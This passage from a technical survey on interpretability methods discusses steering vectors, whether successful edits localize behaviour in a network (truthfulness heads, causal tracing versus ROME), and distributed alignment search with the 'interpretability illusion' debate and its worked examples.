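leaving out smaller terms. This is the "best of N tries" calculation again, with N = 2^C possible updates. For 208 bits and GSM8K's 7,500 training problems, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. For 131,000 numbers of 16 bits, the formula gives over 900 points, which guarantees nothing unless the vectors compress well.

Only the final update counts towards C, because the bound covers every update of that length at once. Zhu and colleagues exploit this by first training a model with far more freedom, then compressing what it learned into a tiny update. But the bound applies only to how well accuracy carries over to new problems of the same kind, not to what the 208 bits change inside the network.

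Some of the gain may not depend on correct feedback. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with random rewards on two OLMo-2 checkpoints of the same size. Given the same attempts and rewards, one checkpoint rose from 13.5% to as much as 80.0%, while the other started at 2.5% and never exceeded 9.5%. Training with random rewards is therefore a natural control for few-parameter training, because it measures how much a given model improves when the reward carries no information about correctness.

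Small updates can also fail. Cai and colleagues recovered over 85% of the gain from reinforcement learning on most tasks by training one vector per layer. When the model had to imitate teachers trained in other ways, the same method did much worse, and some runs collapsed. Successful imitation with so few parameters is therefore some evidence that the required change was simple, but not that the vectors found are the only ones that work.

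### Which curves should a paper report?

A single best result doesn't show how much freedom the search needed. Extending the calculation for 100 prompts shows what plotting the effect against rank would add. Suppose the real target gives gradients with an average cosine of 0.14, the value that Cai and colleagues measured near the output, while a control target gives unrelated gradients. Each entry is the typical effect on the training prompts, as a share of the effect that a separate vector for each prompt would achieve.

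| Rank | Real target, searched subspace | Control target, searched subspace | Real target, random subspace (d = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

At rank 100, the subspace for the real target has a much larger effect than a random subspace, but no larger than the one for the control. The evidence for something shared comes from rank 1, where the real effect is almost four times the control effect. On a new prompt, the rank-1 vector for the real target would still have an effect of about 0.36, while the one for the control would do no better than a random vector.

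For a curve over norm, the researcher should repeat the optimization under each limit instead of shrinking one long vector, because the best short vector may point in a different direction. The horizontal axis should show the norm relative to natural differences at that layer. A real effect that appears within the ordinary range, at a much smaller norm than the control effect, is more informative than a higher maximum at thirty times that range. A curve over the number of parameters should also state their precision, since the number of bits limits what an update can store.

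The control has to allow the same shortcuts as the real target. If the real target is one fixed output for all prompts, the control should be another fixed output. The control also needs the same tuning. Morris and colleagues tried seven learning rates for every update size and kept the best, averaged over three runs, so a control trained with a single learning rate would look weaker for that reason alone.

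Each point should show all the runs, or at least their average and spread. In the random-reward experiment, the stronger checkpoint's best run ended at 80.0%, but the average gain across the same attempts was only 4.5 percentage points.

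## Does steering from one place show that the behaviour is located there?

Limiting where an optimizer may act, like limiting the number of trained parameters, can make its success more meaningful. Researchers pick a small part of the network, edit the activations there, and take the resulting change in behaviour as evidence that the behaviour is located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* by running the same optimizer at randomly chosen places.

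### Sixteen heads for truthfulness

Earlier work seemed to show that truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a 2023 model, sits in 16 of its 1,024 attention heads (32 in each of 32 layers). The method comes from *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) and uses TruthfulQA, 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question has about three true answers and four false ones.

1. For every head, train a linear probe on the head's output (128 numbers) to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many heads' probes do no better than chance, while the best reaches 83.3%.
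2. Keep the heads with the most accurate probes.
3. At each of these heads, compute the difference between the average output for true answers and the average for false ones.
4. While the model writes its own answers, push each head's output in that direction, in proportion to how much the output normally varies along it.

Judge models then rate the answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main score is the product of the two. If only truthfulness counted, a model could get full marks by declining every question.

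Wang and Veitch first repeated this edit at 16 random sets of 16 heads. Editing the heads chosen by the probes scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. The earlier work had also found that editing all 1,024 heads made the answers no more truthful than editing the chosen 16. Most readers would have concluded from these results that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

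### The same comparison with an optimized edit

A difference of means is only one of the vectors that one could add at a head. To find out how well a place can control the behaviour, Wang and Veitch looked for the best edit there. They paired true and false answers to the same question and trained the edit to minimize

[ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2τ) ]².

Here x is the question, y⁺ is a true answer and y⁻ is a false one. π₀ is the probability the original model gives an answer, and π is the probability the edited model gives it. The loss is zero when the edit has raised the odds of the true answer over the false one by a factor of e^(1/(2τ)). Wang and Veitch tried five values of τ, which give factors from 2.7 to 148.

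The edit adds a single direction to the residual stream at each layer it touches:

r′ = r + (a·o) × (sum of W_h b_h over the chosen heads).

The vector o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, and W_h is the matrix through which head h writes into the residual stream. Training adjusts b_h, which determines what the edit writes through head h, and a, which determines how strongly it writes for a given input. The edit is a rank-1 update of the layer's weights, restricted to the chosen heads. As an upper bound, Wang and Veitch trained the same kind of update without restricting the heads.

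| Where the edit acts | Difference of means | Optimized edit |
|---|---|---|
| 16 heads with the most accurate probes | clear improvement | about as good as the ceiling |
| 16 random heads | often no noticeable effect | often about as good as the ceiling |
| 1 random head | – | as good as the ceiling for 5 of 24 heads |

The random sets in the second row are the same in both columns, so only the quality of the edit changed. None of the five successful single heads had an accurate probe. If 5 of 24 randomly drawn heads work, then between 70 and 430 of the model's 1,024 heads probably do (a 95% interval).

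We should expect many heads to work, because they all write into the same residual stream. Each head can write to a 128-dimensional subspace of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. If that subspace is unrelated to the gradient, then by the rule for random subspaces, the best vector from one head has √(128/4096) ≈ 18% of the effect of the best unrestricted vector of equal norm. A vector about six times as long would make up the difference, and the loss doesn't penalize length. The task may also be easy to influence from anywhere. A general shift towards scepticism about popular beliefs would improve many answers on TruthfulQA, and that shift would barely need to depend on the question.

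The experiment is less local than "a single head" suggests, because only the vectors b_h are limited to the chosen heads. The vector a still reads every head in the layer. An edit at one random head therefore trains 128 numbers that determine what to write and 4,096 that determine when to write it, and the timing can depend on the other 31 heads. This doesn't restore support for the original claim, because the edits at the 16 chosen heads could also use information from the whole layer. But the results are about where an edit can write, and they don't show that a random head's own output contains enough information to guide the edit.

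The number of parameters may also differ a little. Sixteen heads drawn at random fall in about 13 different layers on average, and each layer adds its own a. If the heads with accurate probes cluster in fewer layers, the optimizer had fewer parameters to adjust for them. A stricter random-location control would draw the random heads from the same layers as the candidates, which would match both the number of parameters and the depth. Any remaining advantage would then come from the heads themselves. Wang and Veitch did adapt the learning rate to the number of heads, so the single-head edits weren't held back by a rate meant for larger edits.

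### Why did the simple edit favour the chosen heads?

The probes and the difference of means use the same activations. Where a probe is inaccurate, the two averages are close together, so their measured difference is mostly noise. Wang and Veitch suggest this as a reason the random heads looked inert.

The training questions have about 3,600 answers. If these are independent and the 128 dimensions have equal variance, the noise in the difference of means has a length of about 2√(128/3,600) = 0.38 standard deviations. The table compares this noise with the true gap between the means at different probe accuracies.

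| Accuracy of the best possible linear probe | True gap between the averages | Cosine between estimated and true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 83% | 1.9 standard deviations | 0.98 |
| 60% | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 52% | 0.1 | 0.25 |

So at the best heads the simple edit pushes almost exactly along the true difference, whereas at a head near chance it pushes with full force in a largely random direction. (Real activations are correlated and several answers share each question, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

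Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, prove that the difference of means is the best single vector for moving the activations of negative examples onto those of positive ones, measured by average squared distance. Even if that vector is estimated perfectly, the proof doesn't guarantee that later layers respond to it more than to another vector of the same length. A head can have almost identical outputs for true and false answers and still be a good place to intervene to change what the model writes.

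A comparison between places is only as reliable as the edit used at each place. When a weak edit works at A and fails at B, the reason may be that the editing method suits A better. The random-location control therefore has to rerun the whole optimization at every random place.

The chosen heads kept a small advantage on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which checks whether the model gives the listed true answers a higher probability than the listed false ones. Optimized edits at the chosen heads did slightly better than those at random heads, though by a smaller margin than with the simple edit. Wang and Veitch consider it possible that these heads matter for what the model "knows" and not for what it writes, but they caution that their results are not rigorous evidence for this. Alternatively, the advantage may be specific to texts like the dataset's own answers, because the probes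 selected heads that respond differently to its true and false answers, and the multiple-choice score uses answers of the same kind. An experiment with new answers in a different style could distinguish between these explanations.

### Facts that can be edited almost anywhere

An earlier result about factual knowledge points the same way. For *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Peter Hase and three colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing:

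1. Run the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and store its activations.
2. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model no longer answers "Seattle".
3. Copy stored activations from a few neighbouring layers into the noisy run, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

They then used ROME, which makes a rank-1 change to the weights of one MLP layer, to replace each fact with a false one. If facts are easiest to change where the model stores them, the edit should work best at layers with a large tracing effect. They measured how much of the variation in editing success each factor explains.

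| What predicts the success of an edit | Share of variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer the edit changes | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both together | 94.8% |

The correlation between tracing effects and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits, and close to zero at most other layers.

Much of the 94.7% may reflect the failure at the last layer. The edits succeeded almost completely (above 96%) at every other layer tested, so there was little variation among those layers for tracing to predict. But the researchers also tried four other tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with several editing methods. In this larger set, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty for tracing to explain, yet tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The connection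 between tracing and edit success was closest when the edit had to restore the right answer on noisy inputs, which is nearly what tracing itself measures.

Edits to layers 4–9 almost always succeed, even though tracing places many of the edited facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20. Hase's team proposes that an edit can override what other layers contribute, and summarizes the idea as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Tracing could still be right on this view, because it measures which activations carry the fact through an ordinary run, while editing measures where a change to the weights can alter the answer. Idle pathways offer a related explanation for the edits' success.

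The same problem arises in unlearning research, where some methods identify the parameters that supposedly store the unwanted knowledge and change only those. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) disputes the assumption that the location of these parameters indicates how effectively such a method removes the knowledge. The survey *SoK* (2025) describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked equally well.

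### How many vectors have the same effect?

Even at a single layer, a successful vector is usually one of many. If g is the gradient of the score on one prompt, then to first order every vector v with g·v = c raises that score by c. In 4,096 dimensions, this equation leaves 4,095 dimensions free. Requiring a specific effect on each of 100 prompts still leaves at least 3,996 free. Which solution the optimizer finds depends on its starting point and on any penalty on the vector's length.

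A steering vector optimized on a single example is the extreme case. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) credits Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) with showing that such vectors can effectively change safety-relevant behaviour. If one of them also works on unrelated prompts, that is informative, because optimizing on one example barely constrains the vector's effect on other prompts. It suggests that the gradients of many prompts share a component, but not that the model normally uses that component.

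Cai and colleagues looked for alternative solutions. They trained one steering vector at each of several layers, froze these vectors, and then trained further sets one at a time, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all earlier ones at its layer. They tested each set by itself. On a collection of science questions, with a distilled Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, the eight sets had similar but not equal effects. The first reached an accuracy of 67.5% and the eighth 62.0%. Later sets generally did worse, and the decline was steeper in smaller models.

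Eight perpendicular vectors needn't mean eight mechanisms. Suppose that only the component along g matters and that the shortest successful vector has norm r. If k perpendicular vectors with norms R₁, …, R_k all have the same effect as that shortest one, then

(r/R₁)² + … + (r/R_k)² ≤ 1,

because the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. Eight vectors of equal norm are possible as soon as that norm reaches √8 ≈ 2.8 times r. At 64 times r, all 4,096 vectors of a perpendicular set can work, and every one of them does so through the same single direction g. But if the first vector already points along g, no vector perpendicular to it has any first-order effect, and a later success has to come from curvature. Comparing the norms would help to distinguish these cases. So would measuring the changes a few layers further on, since perpendicular vectors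 at one layer can produce nearly the same change at a later one.

A direction can be reproducible without being unique. When Cai's team repeated the procedure with teacher models trained in different ways, vectors at the same position in the order resembled each other more than vectors at different positions. A direction may therefore reappear in every run because the training procedure consistently arrives at it, even though many others would also work.

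Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make the stronger claim that behaviour can never single out one vector. Let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into the resulting change in all the output scores. If a nonzero vector v₀ changes none of the scores (Jv₀ = 0), then steering vectors v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the scores to first order. The algebra is correct, but the claim requires the same v₀ to have no effect on any prompt, and such a vector need not exist in a model with more words in its vocabulary than dimensions in its activations.

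Their experiments don't establish that it does. The main test added a random perpendicular vector of length 1 to v and found almost no change in traits such as formality or politeness. Since v was still present, this shows that steering tolerates some noise, but not that another direction can replace v. In a separate test, they gave the added vector the same norm as v, measured the output scores directly, and found a substantial effect. The addition moved the scores 85–105% as much as v had in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54–84% as much in Llama-3.1-8B.

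Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated how many directions are inert by counting those along which activations barely vary, and got 94% of the dimensions for Llama. They acknowledge that they did not verify that low-variance directions lack an effect. The results of Cai and colleagues are evidence against this assumption, because their effective steering vectors lay almost entirely outside the directions of greatest variance.

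Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of computing a vector, the difference of means and the axis of greatest variance. The resulting vectors had cosines between −0.54 and 0.32 but similar effects on the traits. This similarity would be striking if both vectors had large effects, but it would also occur if neither had much effect, and the pair with a cosine of −0.54 gives reason to suspect this. The successive perpendicular vectors and counting equations are better evidence for non-uniqueness.

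### Is a tightly constrained edit more informative?

Wang and Veitch designed their single-head test to answer one defence of the inference from editing. A defender could concede that 16 heads are too many, because success means nothing if someone may edit half the network, but argue that an edit confined to one small place should work only if that place matters.

The defence is partly right, because tightening the constraint did make the evidence stronger, but it remains far too weak to identify a location. As in the unlearning audit, the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier success is when the claim is true than when it is false. For sets of 16 heads, random places often succeed, so success is very weak evidence. For single heads, about 21% of random places succeed. Even if editing the right head always worked, a success would multiply the odds that the edited head is the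 right one by only 1/0.21 ≈ 4.8. Suppose that one head out of 1,024 is responsible for truthfulness and we have no idea which. A successful edit would then raise the odds for the edited head from 1:1,023 to about 1:213.

To judge how tight a constraint is, a researcher has to measure how often the same edit succeeds at random places, and has to do this for each behaviour. The size of the place isn't enough to judge by. An edit to one head touches less than 0.1% of the heads, but its 4,224 trained numbers act at every generated token, and its output passes through all the later layers. If a behaviour requires a detailed, input-dependent change, the success rate at random places might be one in a thousand, and a single success would then be strong evidence.

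A failed search can be more informative than a successful one, because it rules out a large set of edits, provided that the optimizer works elsewhere with the same settings. When Cai and colleagues confined their steering vectors to the 30% of axes along which activations vary most, training no longer produced a meaningful gain. By the rule for random subspaces, an arbitrary subspace of that rank should retain √0.3 ≈ 55% of the best possible effect, so this subspace is unusual.

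How much these results matter also depends on what "located" means. In the weakest sense, a behaviour is located wherever an edit can change it, so any successful edit trivially proves the claim. Monitoring a model's truthfulness by watching 16 heads requires a much stronger sense, in which the behaviour can't change unless those heads change. Wang and Veitch's random edits count against this stronger claim because they change the answers from elsewhere. Wang and Veitch see no useful sense in which a place is "the" location of a behaviour if editing it works no better than editing a random place.

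Comparing one localization method with another doesn't settle the matter either. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that testing a method against locations identified by another attribution method is circular, since this measures only whether the two agree. It offers a testbed in which researchers know which parameters encode the knowledge. There, they could run the same optimized edit at the known location and at random ones, and measure how reliably a successful edit indicates where the knowledge is.

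## How can patching a subspace work when the network does not use it?

When an optimizer chooses the subspace to patch, the patch can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't use on ordinary inputs. This can happen even though patching inserts only values that the network computed on another input, which makes it seem safer than adding an optimized vector.

### What does distributed alignment search optimize?

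Along a unit vector v, a patch from input A into input B adds (v·h_A − v·h_B) v to B's activation. For a subspace of rank k, let V be a matrix whose columns are k perpendicular unit vectors in the subspace. The patched activation is then

h_B + VVᵀ(h_A − h_B).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm with its intermediate variables, then works out what it would output on B if one variable had the value it has on A. Call this output y_AB. DAS looks for the V that minimizes

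average over pairs (A, B) of loss(M(B, patched from A), y_AB).

Here M is the frozen network. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the patched network outputs y_AB.

One of their examples shows why patching individual neurons isn't always enough. A network with two hidden neurons computes whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its activation is h = x₁(0.94, 0.34) + x₂(−0.34, 0.94), and it outputs "true" if the entries of h sum to more than 1.8. To change x₁ from 0 to 1 in a run on (0, 1), we can patch from a run on (1, 1). Replacing only the first neuron gives a sum of 1.54, so the network wrongly outputs "false". Patching along (0.94, 0.34) gives 1.88 and the correct output. On a harder task, where a small network compared two pairs of objects, DAS reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, while the best match with groups of individual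 neurons reached 73%.

### A patch that works through an unused direction

Makelov and colleagues showed how this search can mislead. Suppose input A has the activation (1, 0), input B has (−1, 0), and the rest of the network reads only the second coordinate. That coordinate is 0 for both inputs, so this activation can't tell the later layers which input the network received. Now patch from A into B along v = (1, 1)/√2:

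1. A's value along v is 1/√2 and B's is −1/√2, a difference of √2.
2. The patch therefore adds √2 × v = (1, 1) to B's activation.
3. The patched activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate has risen from 0 to 1, so the output moves. Patching from B into A gives (0, −1) and moves the output the other way. Someone who saw only these outputs would conclude that the network uses v to tell A from B.

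The vector v combines two axes. The first is causally disconnected, which means that no value along it affects the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because both inputs have the value 0 along it. Patching along either axis alone would therefore not change the output. Patching along v does, because it takes the difference between A and B along the disconnected axis and adds part of it along the dormant one.

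An optimizer will favour an equal mix of the disconnected and dormant directions. For v = (cos α, sin α), the patched activation is (cos 2α, sin 2α), so the shift in the second coordinate is largest at α = 45°. Makelov and colleagues prove more generally that if every input has the same value along the dormant direction, the shift along it equals the inputs' difference along the disconnected direction multiplied by cos α sin α, a factor of at most one half.

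This patch doesn't show the warning signs of an overlong steering vector. A patch along a unit vector can't be longer than the natural difference between the two activations, and it gives the patched activation the same value along v as A. Only the combination of coordinates in (0, 1) is unnatural, in particular the value along an axis that the researcher had no reason to examine.

If the network's output does distinguish A from B, some other route must carry the difference. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies a number x to its output through three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the third unit carries the number. Patching from a run on 5 into a run on 1 along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third unit would have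 given the same output, but this patch does not change that unit.

### Why do MLP layers offer such pairs?

The second matrix of an MLP layer, the down-projection, maps the layer's hidden vector to the smaller residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the hidden vector has 3,072 entries and the residual stream has 768. The down-projection's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. The matrix maps every direction in this null space to zero, so these directions are disconnected.

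Suitable dormant directions are also easy to find. The down-projection can produce any vector in the residual stream, so every direction that later layers read has some hidden direction that writes to it.

Finally, the two inputs must differ within the null space. The MLP receives its input from the residual stream, so a feature that is only passing through the stream also affects the hidden vector. Makelov and colleagues found that the nonlinearity and the projection onto the null space roughly preserve the geometry of the activations. In all but the first layer of GPT-2 small, a linear fit explained about 80% or more of the variance in the quantities they compared. They therefore expect a misleading direction in every MLP layer between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. They demonstrated such directions in two tasks.

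### Swapping two names in GPT-2

The first task uses sentences such as "Then, Mary and John had lots of fun at the school. Afterwards, John gave a ring to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had already analysed how GPT-2 small does this. Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal into the residual stream that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and contributes very little.

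Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in the hidden vector of this MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, places, objects and sentence patterns. Each patch came from the same sentence with the first two names swapped, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John". The table shows the average percentage fall in the difference between the "Mary" and "John" scores, where a 100% fall would make them equal, and how often the model's prediction became "John".

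| What the patch replaces | Fall in score difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden vector of the MLP | −8% | 0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part the key heads can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

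In the MLP, removing the disconnected part destroys most of the effect, even though that part cannot affect the output by itself. The test rescales the remaining part to length 1, which makes it more effective than it was within v. After correcting for this, and assuming the scores respond linearly, about 84% of the original effect depended on the disconnected part. The two parts had lengths of about 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mix that the theory predicts.

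Replacing the whole hidden vector made the model slightly more confident in the right name. This larger patch includes the DAS direction but does not reproduce the effect of patching that direction alone. The two-dimensional example behaves the same way. Patching both coordinates from A into B gives (1, 0), which is A's own activation, and the second coordinate stays at 0. The effect appears only when the patch separates values that ordinarily occur together.

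The same happened at higher rank. Patching a rank-100 DAS subspace in the MLP lowered the score difference by 62%. Makelov and colleagues then split each of its 100 basis vectors into a disconnected part and the rest. When they patched the 200-dimensional subspace spanned by these parts, the effect fell to 17%. Enlarging a subspace in the residual stream in a similar way changed the effect only from 190% to 200%.

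They also ran the search with random matrices in place of the MLP's weights, adding to the real layer's output only the change the patch produced. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect, so whether such a direction exists depends on where the MLP is in the network rather than on what it has learned.

The DAS direction in the residual stream passed several further checks. Makelov and colleagues used a method other than DAS to compute the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of the name-copying heads. Its cosine with the DAS direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Only the attention heads already known to write the position signal wrote different values along the DAS direction for the two name orders. The residual stream is also a bottleneck, so the signal cannot bypass the patch through a parallel route at the same token position. Makelov and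 colleagues therefore recommend running searches such as DAS in the residual stream and checking more than the final output.

### From patches to edited facts

In the second task, Makelov and colleagues patched between facts in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the same model. For each of 40 pairs of facts, they trained a direction in an MLP layer to make the model give one subject's answer for the other, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Many of the patches succeeded, but patching had almost no effect when they removed the disconnected part of the direction or patched the whole hidden vector instead.

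These patches closely resemble ROME's rank-1 edits, which replace the down-projection W with W + abᵀ. For a hidden vector h, the two methods change the MLP's output by

- (b·h) a for the edit,
- (v·h_A − v·h) Wv for the patch.

A rank-one edit adds abᵀ to the MLP's output weights W, so it measures the hidden activation h along b and writes the result along a. For any patch along v from A into B, setting a = (v·h_A − v·h_B) Wv and choosing any b with b·h_B = 1 gives an edit that changes the MLP's output at the patched token exactly as the patch does. The edit also acts at every other token, but this made a negligible difference in the experiments.

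Turning an edit into a patch is harder, because v has length 1, which limits how much a patch can write. Makelov and colleagues therefore allowed v to have any length and replaced h with h − (v·h)v. In layers 20 to 35, this closely approximated the ROME edits. Without the disconnected part of v, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained.

This gives a mechanistic reason why edits can work in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact, as Hase's team found. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that plays no part in storing the fact. This isn't a flaw in the edit, since its purpose is to change the model.

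### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call the MLP direction an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include several developers of DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to both the definition and the experiments.

They object that, under this definition, a sound explanation can fail the test of removing the disconnected part. In the copying network, the third unit plainly carries the number, but the output depends only on the combination (0, 2, 1) of the hidden units. Most of the third unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), is perpendicular to that combination, and the part that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this part alone keeps only 20% of the effect, so a patch from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5.

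This calculation leaves the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which restores the whole effect, although Wu and colleagues expected the rescaling to strengthen their objection. Rescaling does the same for the misleading direction, so the copying network is a problem for either version of the test.

| Direction in the copying network | Effect left, original length | Effect left, rescaled to length 1 |
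|---|---|---|
| Third unit, (0, 0, 1) | 20% | 100% |
| Misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 40% | 100% |

The test fails here because it treats all three units as one component. Suppose instead that the first two units belong to an MLP and the third to the residual stream, and apply the test to each component separately. Removing the disconnected part of (1, 1)/√2 in the MLP leaves (0, 1), which has no effect. The third unit has no disconnected part, so it keeps its full effect. The test can therefore work only if the boundaries between components are meaningful. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and defend it by pointing out that attention heads and MLPs have turned out to do different kinds of work.

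Wu and colleagues also argue more generally that the variation in activations across real inputs need not avoid the null space of the next matrix. A direction that describes this variation well will therefore usually have a disconnected part. They agree that the MLP directions Makelov and colleagues describe will be common, but regard them as facts about how the network represents its inputs. In the copying network, one can rewrite the output as x − x + x. On this view, the misleading direction carries the first x, and a patch along it changes this term but leaves −x in place.

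Makelov and colleagues consider the same possibility, that GPT-2's MLP contains two position signals that cancel and the patch separates them. They think it unlikely that strong signals would cancel almost exactly in one MLP layer after another, and the experiment with random weights shows that a learned pair of signals is not needed to explain the patch's effect. Their argument makes cancellation less plausible but does not rule it out in a particular layer.

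Wu and colleagues make more specific objections to the experiments. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. In their own work they routinely see much higher figures, such as about 85% on a reasoning task. They add that the score difference can fall a lot without any important change. For example, if the model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505, lowering this to 0.5025 reduces the score difference by about 50%.

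That example doesn't describe GPT-2's behaviour on these sentences. The average score difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% fall in that difference reduces the odds to roughly 6 to 1. A low interchange accuracy also doesn't show that a component is irrelevant. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on single attention heads in layer 8, every head scored about 0%, including the two that the earlier analysis identified as carrying the position signal. Several heads contribute to the answer, so changing one is rarely enough to change it.

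Wu and colleagues' criticism of the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce the other fact's answer, which many directions could do without representing anything about geography. Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples, and that they would not endorse this design. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about DAS used as intended. This problem affects the comparison with ROME less, because a ROME edit also targets a single fact.

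When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got nearly the same results, with 4% accuracy in the MLP and about 70% in the residual stream. The dispute is therefore mostly about interpretation. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can shift the output as intended on held-out sentences while depending mainly on variation that the next matrix discards. Wu and colleagues showed that a large disconnected part is not enough to discredit a direction. They also showed that the evidence from trained models consists of one direction that rarely changes the answer and a set of directions each fitted to a single pair. No one has yet shown a direction that depends mainly on discarded variation reaching high interchange accuracy after training on many examples.

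The result of patching the MLP's whole hidden vector matters more than the label in deciding whether the MLP supplies the position signal on ordinary inputs. That patch gives the later layers exactly what the MLP would have written for the swapped sentence, and the model still answers "Mary" with slightly more confidence.

### When does it matter that a patched activation is unnatural?

Patched activations often differ from any that the network produces by itself, and *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to avoid. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, at a distance of √2 × r from the centre. If a researcher patches enough pairs,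 some results will fall outside the original region unless that region is a box aligned with the patched axes. Grant and colleagues also measured the distance between natural and altered activations for three methods: patching with a difference of means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of DAS. For each method, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

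Some of these departures are harmless. If the unnatural part of an activation lies in the null space of the next matrix, it doesn't affect the rest of the computation. The same is true if the patch changes only the size of a value and later layers respond only to its sign. In the two-dimensional example, the patched activation (0, 1) is unnatural in both coordinates, but the result comes entirely from the 1 in the second.

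A departure from natural activations can invalidate a claim about the network's mechanism when it activates a hidden pathway, one that is silent on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that answers "A" if the sum of three units is positive. The third unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative.

| Activation | Third unit | Sum of all three units |
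|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus the difference of means | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus the difference of means | 0 | 0.25 |

Adding the difference of class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), changes the network's answer to "A" for both B inputs. For the first input, the answer comes entirely from the third unit, which no natural input activates. For the second, it comes from a unit that natural A inputs also activate. The outputs don't show that the intervention works in two different ways. No optimizer chose this vector, so avoiding optimization doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

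A hidden pathway may also affect the output only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context value and a third possible answer, "C", to the network. With a context value of 0.8, no natural input leads to "C", but the first patched input does. At 0.7, the same patched input still gives "A", so a test restricted to lower context values would miss the problem.

Whether a departure matters therefore depends on the claim. A hidden pathway is acceptable if a researcher wants to control the output and the intervention works in every context where it will run, but it undermines the claim that the network uses the patched subspace on ordinary inputs. Even a departure that never changes the output can invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer, because that layer may respond to the departure before a later layer cancels the effect.

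As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues propose penalizing unnatural activations during the search. For each patch, they average natural activations in which the variables have the values the patch should produce. They then add a penalty, weighted by ε, to the DAS loss. The penalty grows with the distance and angle between the patched activation and this average. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, small values of ε made the patched activations more natural without lowering interchange accuracy. In experiments with artificial data, training on a version of the penalty alone gave directions that transferred better to classes the search had not seen.

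The two-dimensional example shows the limits of this remedy. The natural target of a patch from A into B is A's activation, (1, 0), and the penalty grows as α moves away from 0. If the search maximizes the second coordinate minus ε/2 times the squared distance from the target, the best angle satisfies tan 2α = 1/ε. The misleading direction then keeps 99.5% of its maximum effect at ε = 0.1 and 71% at ε = 1. Grant and colleagues warn that smaller departures don't guarantee that there are no hidden pathways.

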